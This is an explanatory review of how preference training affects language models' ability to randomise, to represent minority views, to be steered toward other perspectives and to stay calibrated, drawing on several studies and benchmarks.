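Preference training with DPO, applied after SFT, made the models easier to beat in all four comparisons. In rock-paper-scissors, SFT lowered performance by 4 to 6 points, and DPO lowered it by a further 10 to 13. In hide-and-seek, SFT did more of the damage, lowering performance by 45 to 52 points before DPO lowered it by another 32 to 36.

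The test may overstate how random the base models are, because the program predicted each move from the next token alone, while the actual move came from the full reply. A model whose first token was a poor guide to its eventual move would have been harder to beat without being any more random.

### Choosing a mixture and carrying it out

A model can score badly at rock-paper-scissors because it failed to work out the right mixture of moves or because it worked it out but failed to play it, and the score alone does not show which. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024) describes a model that had learned about mixed equilibria but could not play one, even when the prompt called for it. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested the two steps separately.

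The first test was a game called asymmetric matching pennies. Row wants to match Column, and Column wants to avoid a match. All the prizes are one or two times a base prize, except Row's prize for Top and Left, which is $k$ times the base prize. With a base prize of $10 and $k = 4$, the earnings are:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $40, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
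| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

Let $p$ be the probability that Row plays Top. If Left and Right earned Column different amounts on average, Column would always choose the better one, and Row could exploit that. In equilibrium they must earn the same:

$$10p + 20(1-p) = 20p + 10(1-p)$$

This gives $p = 1/2$. Let $q$ be the probability that Column plays Left. By the same reasoning, Top and Bottom must earn Row the same:

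$$40q + 10(1-q) = 10q + 20(1-q)$$

This gives $q = 1/4$, and in general $q = 1/k$. Doubling Row's top prize from $20 to $40 therefore halves how often Column should play Left but leaves Row's own mixture unchanged, so a player who simply goes for the big prize will play Row's part incorrectly.

In the second test, which had no opponent or prizes, Foster told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 1/3, and another letter the rest of the time. The model did not have to work out the right probabilities, so any error had to come from carrying them out.

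Foster ran both tests on three open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three frontier models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each decision took place in a new conversation. Every prompt had twelve versions, which varied the letters for the actions and their order.

When the models reasoned before answering, all six favoured Top, the move that could win Row's big prize. At $k = 8$ they played it in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% an earlier experiment found among people. If Row always plays Top, Column can always play Right and earn $20, a third more than the $15 it earns in equilibrium.

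At $k = 2$, where both players should mix equally, the models did almost no mixing on any single prompt. Gemma 4 chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models did so nearly every time, so an opponent who knew the prompt could have predicted the move. Across all prompts, every model still played Top as Row in 49% to 50% of replies, close to the correct 50%, because Top came first in half the prompts.

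The models did no better when Foster gave them the probabilities. With reasoning on, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter every time the two probabilities were unequal. Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) had found the same abrupt switch in earlier models. When asked for a 1 with 49% probability and a 0 otherwise, those models almost always answered 0. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum made practically no difference.

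When the models were shown their earlier choices, their totals improved, but the sequences had obvious patterns. For a 50/50 mixture, five of Foster's six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas independent draws would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while independent draws would produce that split in about 12 of the 48. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports similar alternation in repeated matching pennies. With sampling randomness switched off, one player could win every round even though both players' overall frequencies matched the equilibrium.

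The main problem for some of these models was applying game theory, not knowing it. Foster read 48 sampled replies from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku. In 45 of them the model worked out the equilibrium mixture correctly, and in all 48 it then argued for a single action. One Gemma 4 reply said that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

This reasoning is partly right. When the opponent plays the equilibrium mixture, both actions have the same average payoff, so picking either one loses nothing in a single round. But if many users hand similar decisions to the same model, and its reasoning leads every copy to the same action, an opponent who has watched a few copies can beat the rest.

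Foster's study alone can't show that preference training is the cause, because it includes no base models. People also chase the big prize, so models could have picked up the habit from pretraining text. Some of the rigidity comes from reasoning before answering. When Qwen3.8 reasoned first, its average error on the stated probabilities rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points, with no change to its weights. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) provides stronger evidence that tuning is a cause. Tuned models sampled worse than their own base models in every family where the two could be compared. The gap grew with each stage of tuning, so this result can't be attributed to preference training alone either.

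### What a source of randomness repairs

Foster then repeated both tests with a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The models could decide whether to use it and how to turn the number into a choice. In the table, errors are average distances from the correct frequencies, in percentage points. The opponent's gain is how much an opponent could earn above the equilibrium amount by studying half of a model's replies to a prompt and then playing against the other half. Each arrow runs from the result without the tool to the result with it.

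| Model | Tool use in the game, k = 4 and 8 | Error, stated probabilities | Error, game | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 99% | 16.8 → 2.1 | 17.3 → 2.2 | 25.8% → −1.5% |
| Luna | 85% | 18.7 → 2.7 | 19.5 → 4.8 | 23.6% → 3.7% |
| Gemini | 62% | 15.5 → 3.0 | 17.1 → 12.0 | 15.9% → 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 18.4 → 1.4 | 22.2 → 8.5 | 21.5% → 3.9% |
| Nemotron | 94% | 18.7 → 1.0 | 25.2 → 5.4 | 56.2% → 13.7% |
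| Gemma 4 | 7% | 17.6 → 0.9 | 18.5 → 19.1 | 24.1% → 11.1% |

The remaining errors, measured against the stated probabilities, are about as large as chance alone would produce in samples of this size. So the tool fixed nearly all the errors in randomising with known probabilities.

The game results were mixed. For Haiku and Luna, the opponent's remaining gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gemma 4 drew a random number in 98% of its decisions at $k = 2$, but in only 7% once the prizes were unequal, when it mostly went back to playing Top. Nemotron nearly always used the tool, but as Column it played Left 33% of the time at $k = 4$ and 31% at $k = 8$, while the equilibrium rates are 25% and 12.5%. It had carried out stated probabilities almost exactly, so it probably chose the wrong mixture in the game.

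With the tool, Gemma 4's error rose slightly, but the opponent's gain fell by more than half. At $k = 2$, the model used a random draw instead of tending to choose the first action in the list. It still chose Top near 50% of the time overall, but an opponent could no longer predict individual replies.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tested only the decision to randomise. In its game, each player has seven horses of different speeds and races one unused horse per round, and the faster horse earns the point. If a player picks at random from the remaining horses, each of the opponent's horses meets a random rival whatever order the opponent chooses, so no plan can beat random play. In every round, Yang's program offered each model a randomly chosen horse, which the model could accept or ignore.

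Yang tested five tuned models with three kinds of prompt. One told an old Chinese story about a clever horse-racing strategy, one gave only the rules, and one stated that random selection was the equilibrium. The two weaker models rarely selected at random under any prompt. The stronger ones did so much more often when told the equilibrium, particularly against each other. Against weak opponents they played fixed strategies, which makes sense when an opponent is predictable.

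The study is small, with ten tournaments per pair of models, and its score measures only how often a model took the suggested horse. This score can't be used to distinguish a model that ignored the suggestion and randomised in its own way from one that followed a fixed plan. Still, having randomness available was clearly not enough to make the weaker models use it.

A model can also produce the randomness itself. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told tuned models to write a random string and then turn it into a choice by arithmetic. A common method was to add the characters' numeric codes and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options. The string "k7Qz" gives 107 + 55 + 81 + 122 = 365, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If remainders 0, 1 and 2 stand for rock, paper and scissors, the model plays scissors.

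This can work even when the characters are not very random, because adding them smooths out their biases. Suppose the characters are independent and each one's remainder has a total variation distance of 0.2 from an even spread. Misaki and Akiba's upper limit on the bias of the final choice is then multiplied by 0.4 with each extra character, and falls below 0.0001 after ten characters.

With this method, two reasoning models came close to the accuracy of a computer's random number generator. In rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to find patterns in an opponent's moves, the method prevented the losses that came with a plain instruction to choose randomly. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often could not do the arithmetic it requires. Tuning has evidently left capable models with enough randomness in their tokens to make a fair choice, but their direct answers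 don't use it.

### From moves to beliefs

A model can know the odds and still almost always pick the likelier option. Yang and Zhang gave models a genetics problem in which a fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well. Of the fragments already assigned, 1,000 belonged to gene A and 1,500 to gene B, and the final totals had to reflect the genes' true activity. The models correctly reasoned that they should choose A 40% of the time, then chose B almost every time. When Yang and Zhang varied the counts, the models switched to A once its share passed 50%.

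To switch its choice when the odds cross 50%, a model has to track them accurately. But its choices show only which side of 50% its estimate is on, since 51% and 99% lead to the same behaviour. A failure to randomise is therefore weak evidence that the model's beliefs are miscalibrated, and much better evidence that repeated sampling no longer measures them.

These results also can't show that a tuned model has kept its uncertainty about facts, because the prompt either stated the odds or gave numbers from which the model could work them out. A model that can work out a 40/60 split from two counts may still have lost the base model's estimate of how likely it is that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

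Predicting what another player will do comes closer to a test of belief. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. The study used the probability each model gave to each possible decision, so the models did not have to randomise. The base model's probabilities correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons. When both models received the same plain prompt, the base model still did better in about five times as many comparisons as the tuned model.

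Tuned models did better on one-shot games (by about four to one), choices between lotteries (by about two to one) and the first round of the repeated games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that tuning shifts predictions towards how people ought to play, which works until players start to reward and punish each other for earlier moves. Correlation doesn't test calibration, but the base models' advantage in repeated games can't come only from tuned models randomising too little, so tuning must also have changed their predictions of other players' moves.

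## Can a tuned model still represent minority views?

Tuned models predicted people's moves in repeated games less accurately than their base models did. A model with many users faces a similar problem with opinions, because it has to represent views that differ from its usual answer. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this, which it calls kinds of pluralism.

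### Three kinds of pluralism

Take the question "Should voting be compulsory?" and suppose that 80% of a country says no and 20% says yes.

- Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers in one response. The model would set out the case for compulsory voting and the case against it. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
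- Steerable pluralism means adopting whichever view the prompt specifies. If a user asked for a supporter's answer, the model would argue for compulsory voting.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as some population does. Of 100 separate replies, about 80 would say no and 20 would say yes.

A model can't always satisfy all three kinds of pluralism. If it presents both sides every time, it will never match the 80/20 split. Each kind also requires someone to make and defend a choice, such as which answers count as reasonable or which population to match. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model that matches a population will repeat its harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Overton pluralism can instead make a fringe claim look better supported than it is by presenting every view.

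### Shares of people and chances of being right

A view that 20% of people hold is different from a hypothesis that is 20% likely to be true. If a patient has a 20% chance of having a kidney stone, a good scan will move that figure close to 0 or 100. But if a survey finds that 20% of people hold a particular view on compulsory voting, a larger survey will only make that estimate more precise.

The share of people who hold a belief can differ from the probability that it is true. If 20% of people believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the probability that they were right would still be zero. A diagnosis that few people have heard of may be the most likely one.

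Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. To avoid false balance, they suggest stating how certain each answer is or how widely it is supported. Certainty is more useful for factual questions and support for questions of values.

A model may therefore need to treat the two kinds of minority differently. It should mention an unlikely diagnosis when missing it would be harmful, and drop it once a test rules it out. A survey can't rule out a moral view in the same way. Even if support for compulsory voting falls from 20% to 5%, a supporter can reasonably expect the model to state that position fairly and help argue for it.

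The share of people who hold a view is also the probability that a particular stranger holds it, if we know nothing else about the stranger. For example, if 20% of people support compulsory voting, there is a 20% chance that the stranger does. We can therefore test a model's calibration on opinions by asking it to predict individual people's answers.

### What tuned models answer by default

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* According to Sorensen and colleagues' summary, base and tuned GPT-3 and Jurassic models answered questions from US opinion surveys, and the tuned models' answers were less like the US public's than the base models' answers were.

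Sorensen and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and an international set of survey questions. They measured Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and larger the more they differ. After tuning, the distance from US answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The distance between Japanese and US answers was 0.26, so even the base models were further from Americans than Japanese people were. The tuned models also had lower entropy, which accounts for at least part of the increase. A model that always gave the most popular answer would be far from the population's distribution, even though its answer matched the majority view.

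*One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) found that alignment also reduces models' conceptual diversity, or how differently the members of a population understand the same concepts.

More recent benchmarks measure Overton pluralism. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people in the United States and used 60 questions on politics and values. Each person answered three questions, voted on other participants' statements, and rated how well responses from eight models represented their own view. The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A response counted as covering a viewpoint if the group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

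On average, the models covered 39% of the viewpoints on a question. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 17%. Pooling all eight models' responses would have scored 69%, so different models left out different views.

This score counts every viewpoint equally. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. A response that covered only the largest (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 33%, even though it represented about 66% of the people. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted viewpoints by their popularity, the average score was 48%. A response that satisfied only the largest group each time would have scored 52%, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. The omission of minority views may therefore not be the only reason for the low scores. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that members of a large group often disagree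 about whether a response represents them, which makes the threshold of 4 hard to reach.

They also compared their results for seven of the models with an earlier study of political slant. The models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) treats this as proof that covering many views is different from giving safe, centrist answers. The distinction is sound, because a centrist answer can leave out every minority view. But a correlation of that size among seven models could easily be due to chance.

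A model could also score well on coverage by listing every view it can generate, including some that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in a response that people support. If people hold four views and a response lists ten, including those four, its coverage is 100% and its validity is 40%. Such padding is a realistic worry because *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a set of arguments contains.

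A model's coverage of opinions also depends on what the user has already said. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' responses with opinions from online discussions. The models covered fewer of those opinions when the user had revealed a belief.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their scores can't show whether tuning improved or worsened coverage. Tuning may well have improved it, since Lake and colleagues found that tuned models more often include several views in one answer.

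### Rewarding a model for covering more views

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to include more views in an answer if it is rewarded for doing so. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) gave each response up to 1.5 points for how many views it covered from a reference list, up to 0.3 for keeping its views distinct from one another, and up to 0.2 for correct formatting. Each view in a response could match only one view on the list, so a vague sentence could not earn credit for several.

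Without the smaller reward for distinctness, responses kept growing longer during training as the model added near-duplicates to cover more of the list.

On test questions from the same dataset, a trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 47.2, where a higher score means the response expresses more of the reference views. Before this training, the same model scored 27.3 when prompted to cover many views, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with such a prompt. On an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, which uses questions from another source, the trained Qwen3 model scored 0.428, well above the prompted Qwen3 model's 0.337 but below GPT-5.4's 0.441.

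The references were machine-written perspectives that people had reviewed, so they may leave out some minority views. The reward also did not depend on how many people hold each view. A model trained this way learns to mention that some people support compulsory voting, but not that they make up 20% of the country.

### Training toward one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) designed an experiment to separate two problems that surveys of finished models can't distinguish. What they call default collapse occurs when a model's answers concentrate on one perspective although the prompt doesn't ask for any. Steerability loss occurs when explicit instructions to adopt another perspective stop working.

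Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, including individualism versus collectivism and acceptance of hierarchy versus equal standing. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, which made twelve runs per model and method. They held out about half of the questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

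The starting models were GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. GPT-4.1 mini was already a tuned assistant, so its results show the effect of further training, not of tuning a base model. All three went through SFT. In separate runs, Llama-3.1 also went through RLHF and GPT-4.1 mini through DPO.

The table shows average results for Llama-3.1 on questions it had not seen in training. A question counts in the second column only if the model chose the correct answer for each side when told to follow that side. The last row is from a later experiment, described below.

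| Stage | Trained side chosen by default | Both sides followed on request | Both sides recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After SFT toward one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The effect was just as strong on work and family, topics absent from training, so the model had learned to favour a value, not just particular answers.

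However, multiple choice exaggerates the loss. Dierking and colleagues also asked the models to answer in their own words, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning full agreement with the requested view. When they requested the side opposed by training, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12 after SFT, still above the neutral point of 4. The same models almost never chose that side when it appeared as option A or B.

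RLHF narrowed the model's default more as the KL penalty weakened. Here β is the weight of that penalty, so a smaller β means more pressure from the reward. Dierking and colleagues use β for the reciprocal, so their value of 5 is 0.2 here. At β = 0.2, the model chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions, and at β = 0.001 it did so on 92%. In multiple choice, steerability declined faster at smaller β. In free text, it declined with longer training, but the models trained with the weakest reward pressure ended up among the least steerable. These results are less reliable than those for SFT because many of the RLHF models put less than half of their probability on the two answer letters.

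DPO gives the clearest evidence that a model's default can narrow without a similar loss of steerability. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every value of β, which sets the strength of the penalty, but its steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. A developer can therefore give a model a very narrow default without making it much harder to steer, as long as the penalty is strong enough.

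Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement by reversing the preference on a random 25% of the training questions. With the weakest KL penalty, the default was about as narrow as with unanimous preferences (93% against 92%). The reward model had learned the majority's rule and applied it to at least 83% of questions, including new ones. The rewards therefore reflected little of the minority's preference even before the language model was trained, and a weak penalty then widened the remaining gap, as in preference collapse. With 45% of the preferences reversed, the model chose the majority's side by default on 70% of questions.

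Developers don't train deployed models this way. They usually combine many objectives and values, and much of the training teaches models to follow instructions, which may protect steerability. Dierking and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, and GPT-4 wrote the questions, though people reviewed them. The experiment shows that one-sided training can remove steerability, but not how much of it a commercial assistant has lost.

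### Does the model fail to recognise the other view, or refuse to give it?

If a model doesn't answer as a collectivist when instructed to, it may no longer be able to tell which answer is collectivist, or it may be able to tell but still give the other answer. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues described one side of a dimension and asked the model which of two answers matched it, making clear they were not asking for the model's own preference.

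Recognition fell to 11% after SFT, and steerability fell too. Recognition failed on most of the questions where steering failed. In a smaller share of the failures, the model refused despite successful recognition. Dierking and colleagues therefore class most of the failures as "can't" rather than "won't".

But the score of 11% suggests that the model had largely stopped using the description, and is hard to explain by ignorance alone. A model that guessed at random would match both descriptions correctly on about 25% of questions, while one that always chose the trained side would score zero because it would get the other side wrong every time. This also fits the free-text results, in which models could still argue for a position that they failed to choose from two options.

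In the recovery experiment, Dierking and colleagues took the Llama-3.1 models that had lost their steerability and trained them only to match answers to descriptions. Steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%, while their default answer stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. In free text, the models followed requests for either side slightly better than before any of the training. Most of the recovery took only a small number of updates, which also suggests that the first round of training had not erased the knowledge of what each side believes.

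The recovery doesn't prove that poor recognition caused the loss of steerability. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so training on one could have directly improved performance on the other. In Dierking and colleagues' tests on survey data, training models toward the majority opinion of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans lowered steerability from 46% to 31% even though it raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%.

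### Setting a target for how often each view appears

Recognition training restores access to the other view but leaves the default narrow. To widen the default itself, Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty to the RLHF objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p_\pi$ gives the share of responses that express each view, $q$ is a target that the developer chooses, and λ is the weight of the new penalty (they write it as $1/\eta$). At the optimum, the share of each view $s$ is

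$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \beta}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ gives the shares that ordinary RLHF would produce. The result is a compromise between those shares and the target. Within each view, the model's responses keep the proportions they would have had under ordinary RLHF, so the reward still determines how well the model argues each side.

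Suppose a model starts with an even split between two views and 60% of annotators prefer the first. If the reward depends only on the view, ordinary RLHF with β = 0.1 gives a split of about 98/2. Adding a 60/40 target gives 68/32 with λ = 0.9 and 90/10 with λ = 0.1. As β approaches zero, ordinary RLHF removes the second view entirely. How much of it the new objective preserves depends on λ, with about 30% left at λ = 0.9 and about 1% at λ = 0.1.

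Nobody can estimate the shares for every prompt during training, so the practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses pooled ratings. A language model rates each response on a seven-point scale between two sides, and the method compares the ratings from all relevant prompts with the target. The model being trained could meet this target by taking one side on half of the questions and the opposite side on the rest, without varying its answer to the same question. Dierking and colleagues argue that matching the pooled ratings is the more natural aim, because the mix of views across all prompts is what matters in use. But this would not help someone whose view the model never gives on the question they care about.

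Dierking and colleagues tried the method in two runs, each rewarding one side of one dimension while setting a target for another. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 on hierarchy and from 1.12 to 0.67 on individualism, where the drop came mainly from fewer neutral answers. They attribute the proportionally smaller improvement on individualism to a partial conflict between the target and the reward on the other dimension. On the rewarded dimensions, the defaults became as one-sided as before, at 97% and 91%. Dierking and colleagues did not test whether the method also preserves steerability.

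### Steerability in released models

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the base versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that had undergone ordinary post-training. The tasks came from Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In a typical task, the prompt contains a description and several of one person's survey answers, and the model has to predict that person's next answer. In other tasks, it has to generate draws from a numerical distribution or texts of a particular kind.

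Sorensen and colleagues made 76 accuracy comparisons, each between a base model and its tuned version. The tuned version was significantly worse in 35 and significantly better in 7, and nearly all the rest showed no significant difference. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, a task close to what tuned models are trained on. The team tried three prompt formats for each tuned model and kept the best result, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain the losses.

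The tuned models had not become worse at learning from examples in general. On eight benchmarks with a single correct answer, they improved in 8 of 24 comparisons and got worse in only 2. They struggled specifically with tasks where the examples should change the model's answer, such as predicting an unusual person's responses. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may bias models toward certain answers too strongly for a few examples to override, though they did not test this explanation.

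Accuracy depends only on the model's top answer, so overconfidence alone can't lower it. In these 35 cases, tuning must have changed which answer came first. But probabilities often changed much more than accuracy did. On the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, while its average loss on the person's actual answer, calculated as in pretraining, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. The tuned model's top answer was right nearly as often, but when it was wrong, the model gave almost no probability to the answer the person chose.

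Calibration error follows the same pattern in two of the three model families. Each cell in the table gives the error for the base model, then the tuned model, then a model trained with Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen and colleagues' method.

| Predicting individuals' | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey answers | 0.015 / 0.223 / 0.006 | 0.020 / 0.191 / 0.017 | 0.012 / 0.024 / 0.005 |
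| Opinions in the Habermas dataset | 0.069 / 0.239 / 0.116 | 0.050 / 0.198 / 0.032 | 0.084 / 0.055 / 0.037 |
| Answers in a number game | 0.029 / 0.163 / 0.015 | 0.026 / 0.108 / 0.027 | 0.024 / 0.017 / 0.028 |
| Chatbot preferences | 0.041 / 0.194 / 0.020 | 0.046 / 0.189 / 0.048 | 0.075 / 0.049 / 0.046 |
| Choices of flights | 0.040 / 0.271 / 0.011 | 0.035 / 0.228 / 0.038 | 0.070 / 0.038 / 0.046 |

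Tuning made calibration several times worse in every Gemma and Qwen comparison. In the Llama family, the tuned model was better calibrated than the base model on four of the five tasks. The damage therefore depends on how a developer tunes the model. The comparison doesn't show which part of the process is responsible, because each tuned model went through several stages.

### Training on tasks with many valid answers

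Spectrum Tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning on data that contain real variation. For each task, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the task's description at the start of a training text.
2. Add a series of examples from the task in random order, such as one person's answers to different survey questions.
3. Train the model to predict the answers in the series, but not the description or the questions.
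4. In a random 20% of cases, leave out the description and don't train on the first answer, since the model would have no basis for predicting it.

Training goes through the data only once, which limits memorisation. When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description, so it minimises its loss by matching the distribution of real answers. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones, and it minimises its loss by updating its probabilities by the right amount. This is the same kind of loss as in pretraining, so it favours calibration for the same reason.

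Sorensen and colleagues trained the base models, then tested the resulting models on tasks from sources not used in training. The table shows averages across the three model families.

| Measure | Base | Tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the target distribution (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Distinct valid answers in 100 tries, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
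| Distinct valid answers in 100 tries, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

The first row covers seven datasets, including international opinion surveys and draws from an urn. Ordinary tuning increased the divergence in 20 of 21 comparisons. Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in 10, about as well in 10 and worse in 1. The base models placed only about half of their probability on valid answers, while the models trained with Spectrum Tuning placed more than 90% on them.

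The other two rows come from 22 tasks with many correct answers that a program could check. Given only a description of the task, the base models produced valid outputs less than 20% of the time, so their variety was of little use. The tuned models mostly gave valid answers but kept repeating them. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning produced more distinct valid answers than either.

The method mostly matched the base models' accuracy at predicting individuals and rarely beat it. The resulting models also do worse than ordinary tuned models on general benchmarks. In a test with human judges, they produced more distinct valid responses than the other versions on one set of open-ended prompts. They did no better than base models on another set, perhaps because many of those prompts gave detailed instructions about length or format, which the models often failed to follow.

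Sorensen and colleagues also applied Spectrum Tuning to models that had already been through ordinary tuning. These models matched target distributions as well as those trained from base models, with the same average divergence of 0.069. Ordinary tuning therefore doesn't permanently prevent a model from matching a target distribution. But the new training could have taught the models to spread their answers again, so the result doesn't show that the original spread had survived.

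### Is a narrow default a fault if the model can still be steered?

A model needs a default answer when it knows nothing about the user. Dierking and colleagues describe an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products by default but changes it on learning that the user is vegan. Few people would object to that default. Random variation can be worse than a fixed answer, and Sorensen and colleagues (2024) name customer support as a setting where distributional pluralism may be undesirable.

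Sampling views in proportion to their popularity doesn't serve minorities especially well either. As with factual answers, if 80% of users oppose compulsory voting and 20% support it, sampling would match only 68% of users, while always giving the majority's answer would match 80%. Most supporters would still get the opposing answer, and some opponents would now get an answer they disagree with. A model that follows instructions could match everyone who states a view.

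One argument against a narrow default is that some users don't know to ask for anything else. A vegan knows to ask for a different recipe, but someone new to a political question may not know that there is another reasonable answer. A default also reaches many people. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that opinionated advice from models affects users' later judgements, so a model that always gives the majority view might help enlarge that majority. Asking users to state their views is an imperfect remedy, because models covered fewer alternatives when given a user's beliefs.

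The defence of a narrow default also depends on effective steering, but the accuracy losses on Spectrum Suite suggest that steering often works less well after tuning. Developers would need to measure steerability separately, because a test of default answers can't distinguish GPT-4.1 mini after mild DPO from the same model after DPO strong enough to remove most of its steerability.

The case for giving every user the same answer is strongest when the choice is a matter of convenience and users can easily see that other options exist, as with a recipe. If the question is whether voting should be compulsory, a response that sets out both positions can be the same for everyone and still lets users see what else they could ask for. A bare "no" leaves out the other position, even if the model would argue it well on request.

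## Does the lost uncertainty survive inside the model?

A model that answers "no" to every question about compulsory voting may still be able to argue for "yes". A model that answers "Canberra" 100 times out of 100 may still contain an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, even though its samples no longer reveal one. Researchers have looked for such estimates in four ways, but each can succeed even if the model's original uncertainty did not survive preference training.

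| Test | What success would suggest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the output probabilities | Tuning exaggerated the base model's probabilities but kept their order | The correction fits only the questions used to choose it |
| Ask the model | The model can still state what its samples no longer show | The prompt supplied the answer, or tuning taught the model to give plausible numbers |
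| Undo part of the weight change | Calibration can coexist with what the model gained from tuning | The base model's weights put the information back |
| Read the activations | The information is present somewhere in the computation | The wording of the question is enough to predict it |

### Rescaling the probabilities

A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token and then converts the logits into probabilities. The temperature $T$ divides every logit before this conversion:

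$$p_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{z_i}{T}\right)$$

With two answers, this raises the odds between them to the power $1/T$. Suppose a calibrated base model splits 80/20 on one question and 60/40 on another, and tuning raises all its odds to the power 2.5. The 80/20 split goes from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 32 to 1, or about 97/3, and the 60/40 split becomes about 73/27. A temperature of 2.5 restores both original splits exactly. The bias towards typical text can cause this kind of distortion.

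Rewarding one answer over another can change which one is more likely. Rescaling can undo exaggeration, but not this change. In the earlier example of a 60/40 vote, training with β = 0.1 turned a base split of 30/70 between answers A and B into 96/4. Raising the temperature moves 96/4 towards 50/50, but no temperature makes B more likely than A again.

The best-known success for rescaling is a short experiment by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The paper mainly studied base models, which were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options. Their RLHF model, trained to be helpful and harmless, looked very poorly calibrated, but sampling it at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three separate evaluations. Since the same temperature worked on all three, the correction probably wasn't specific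 to one set of questions. This suggests that RLHF had mostly made the model's probabilities too extreme, which a higher temperature can undo. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

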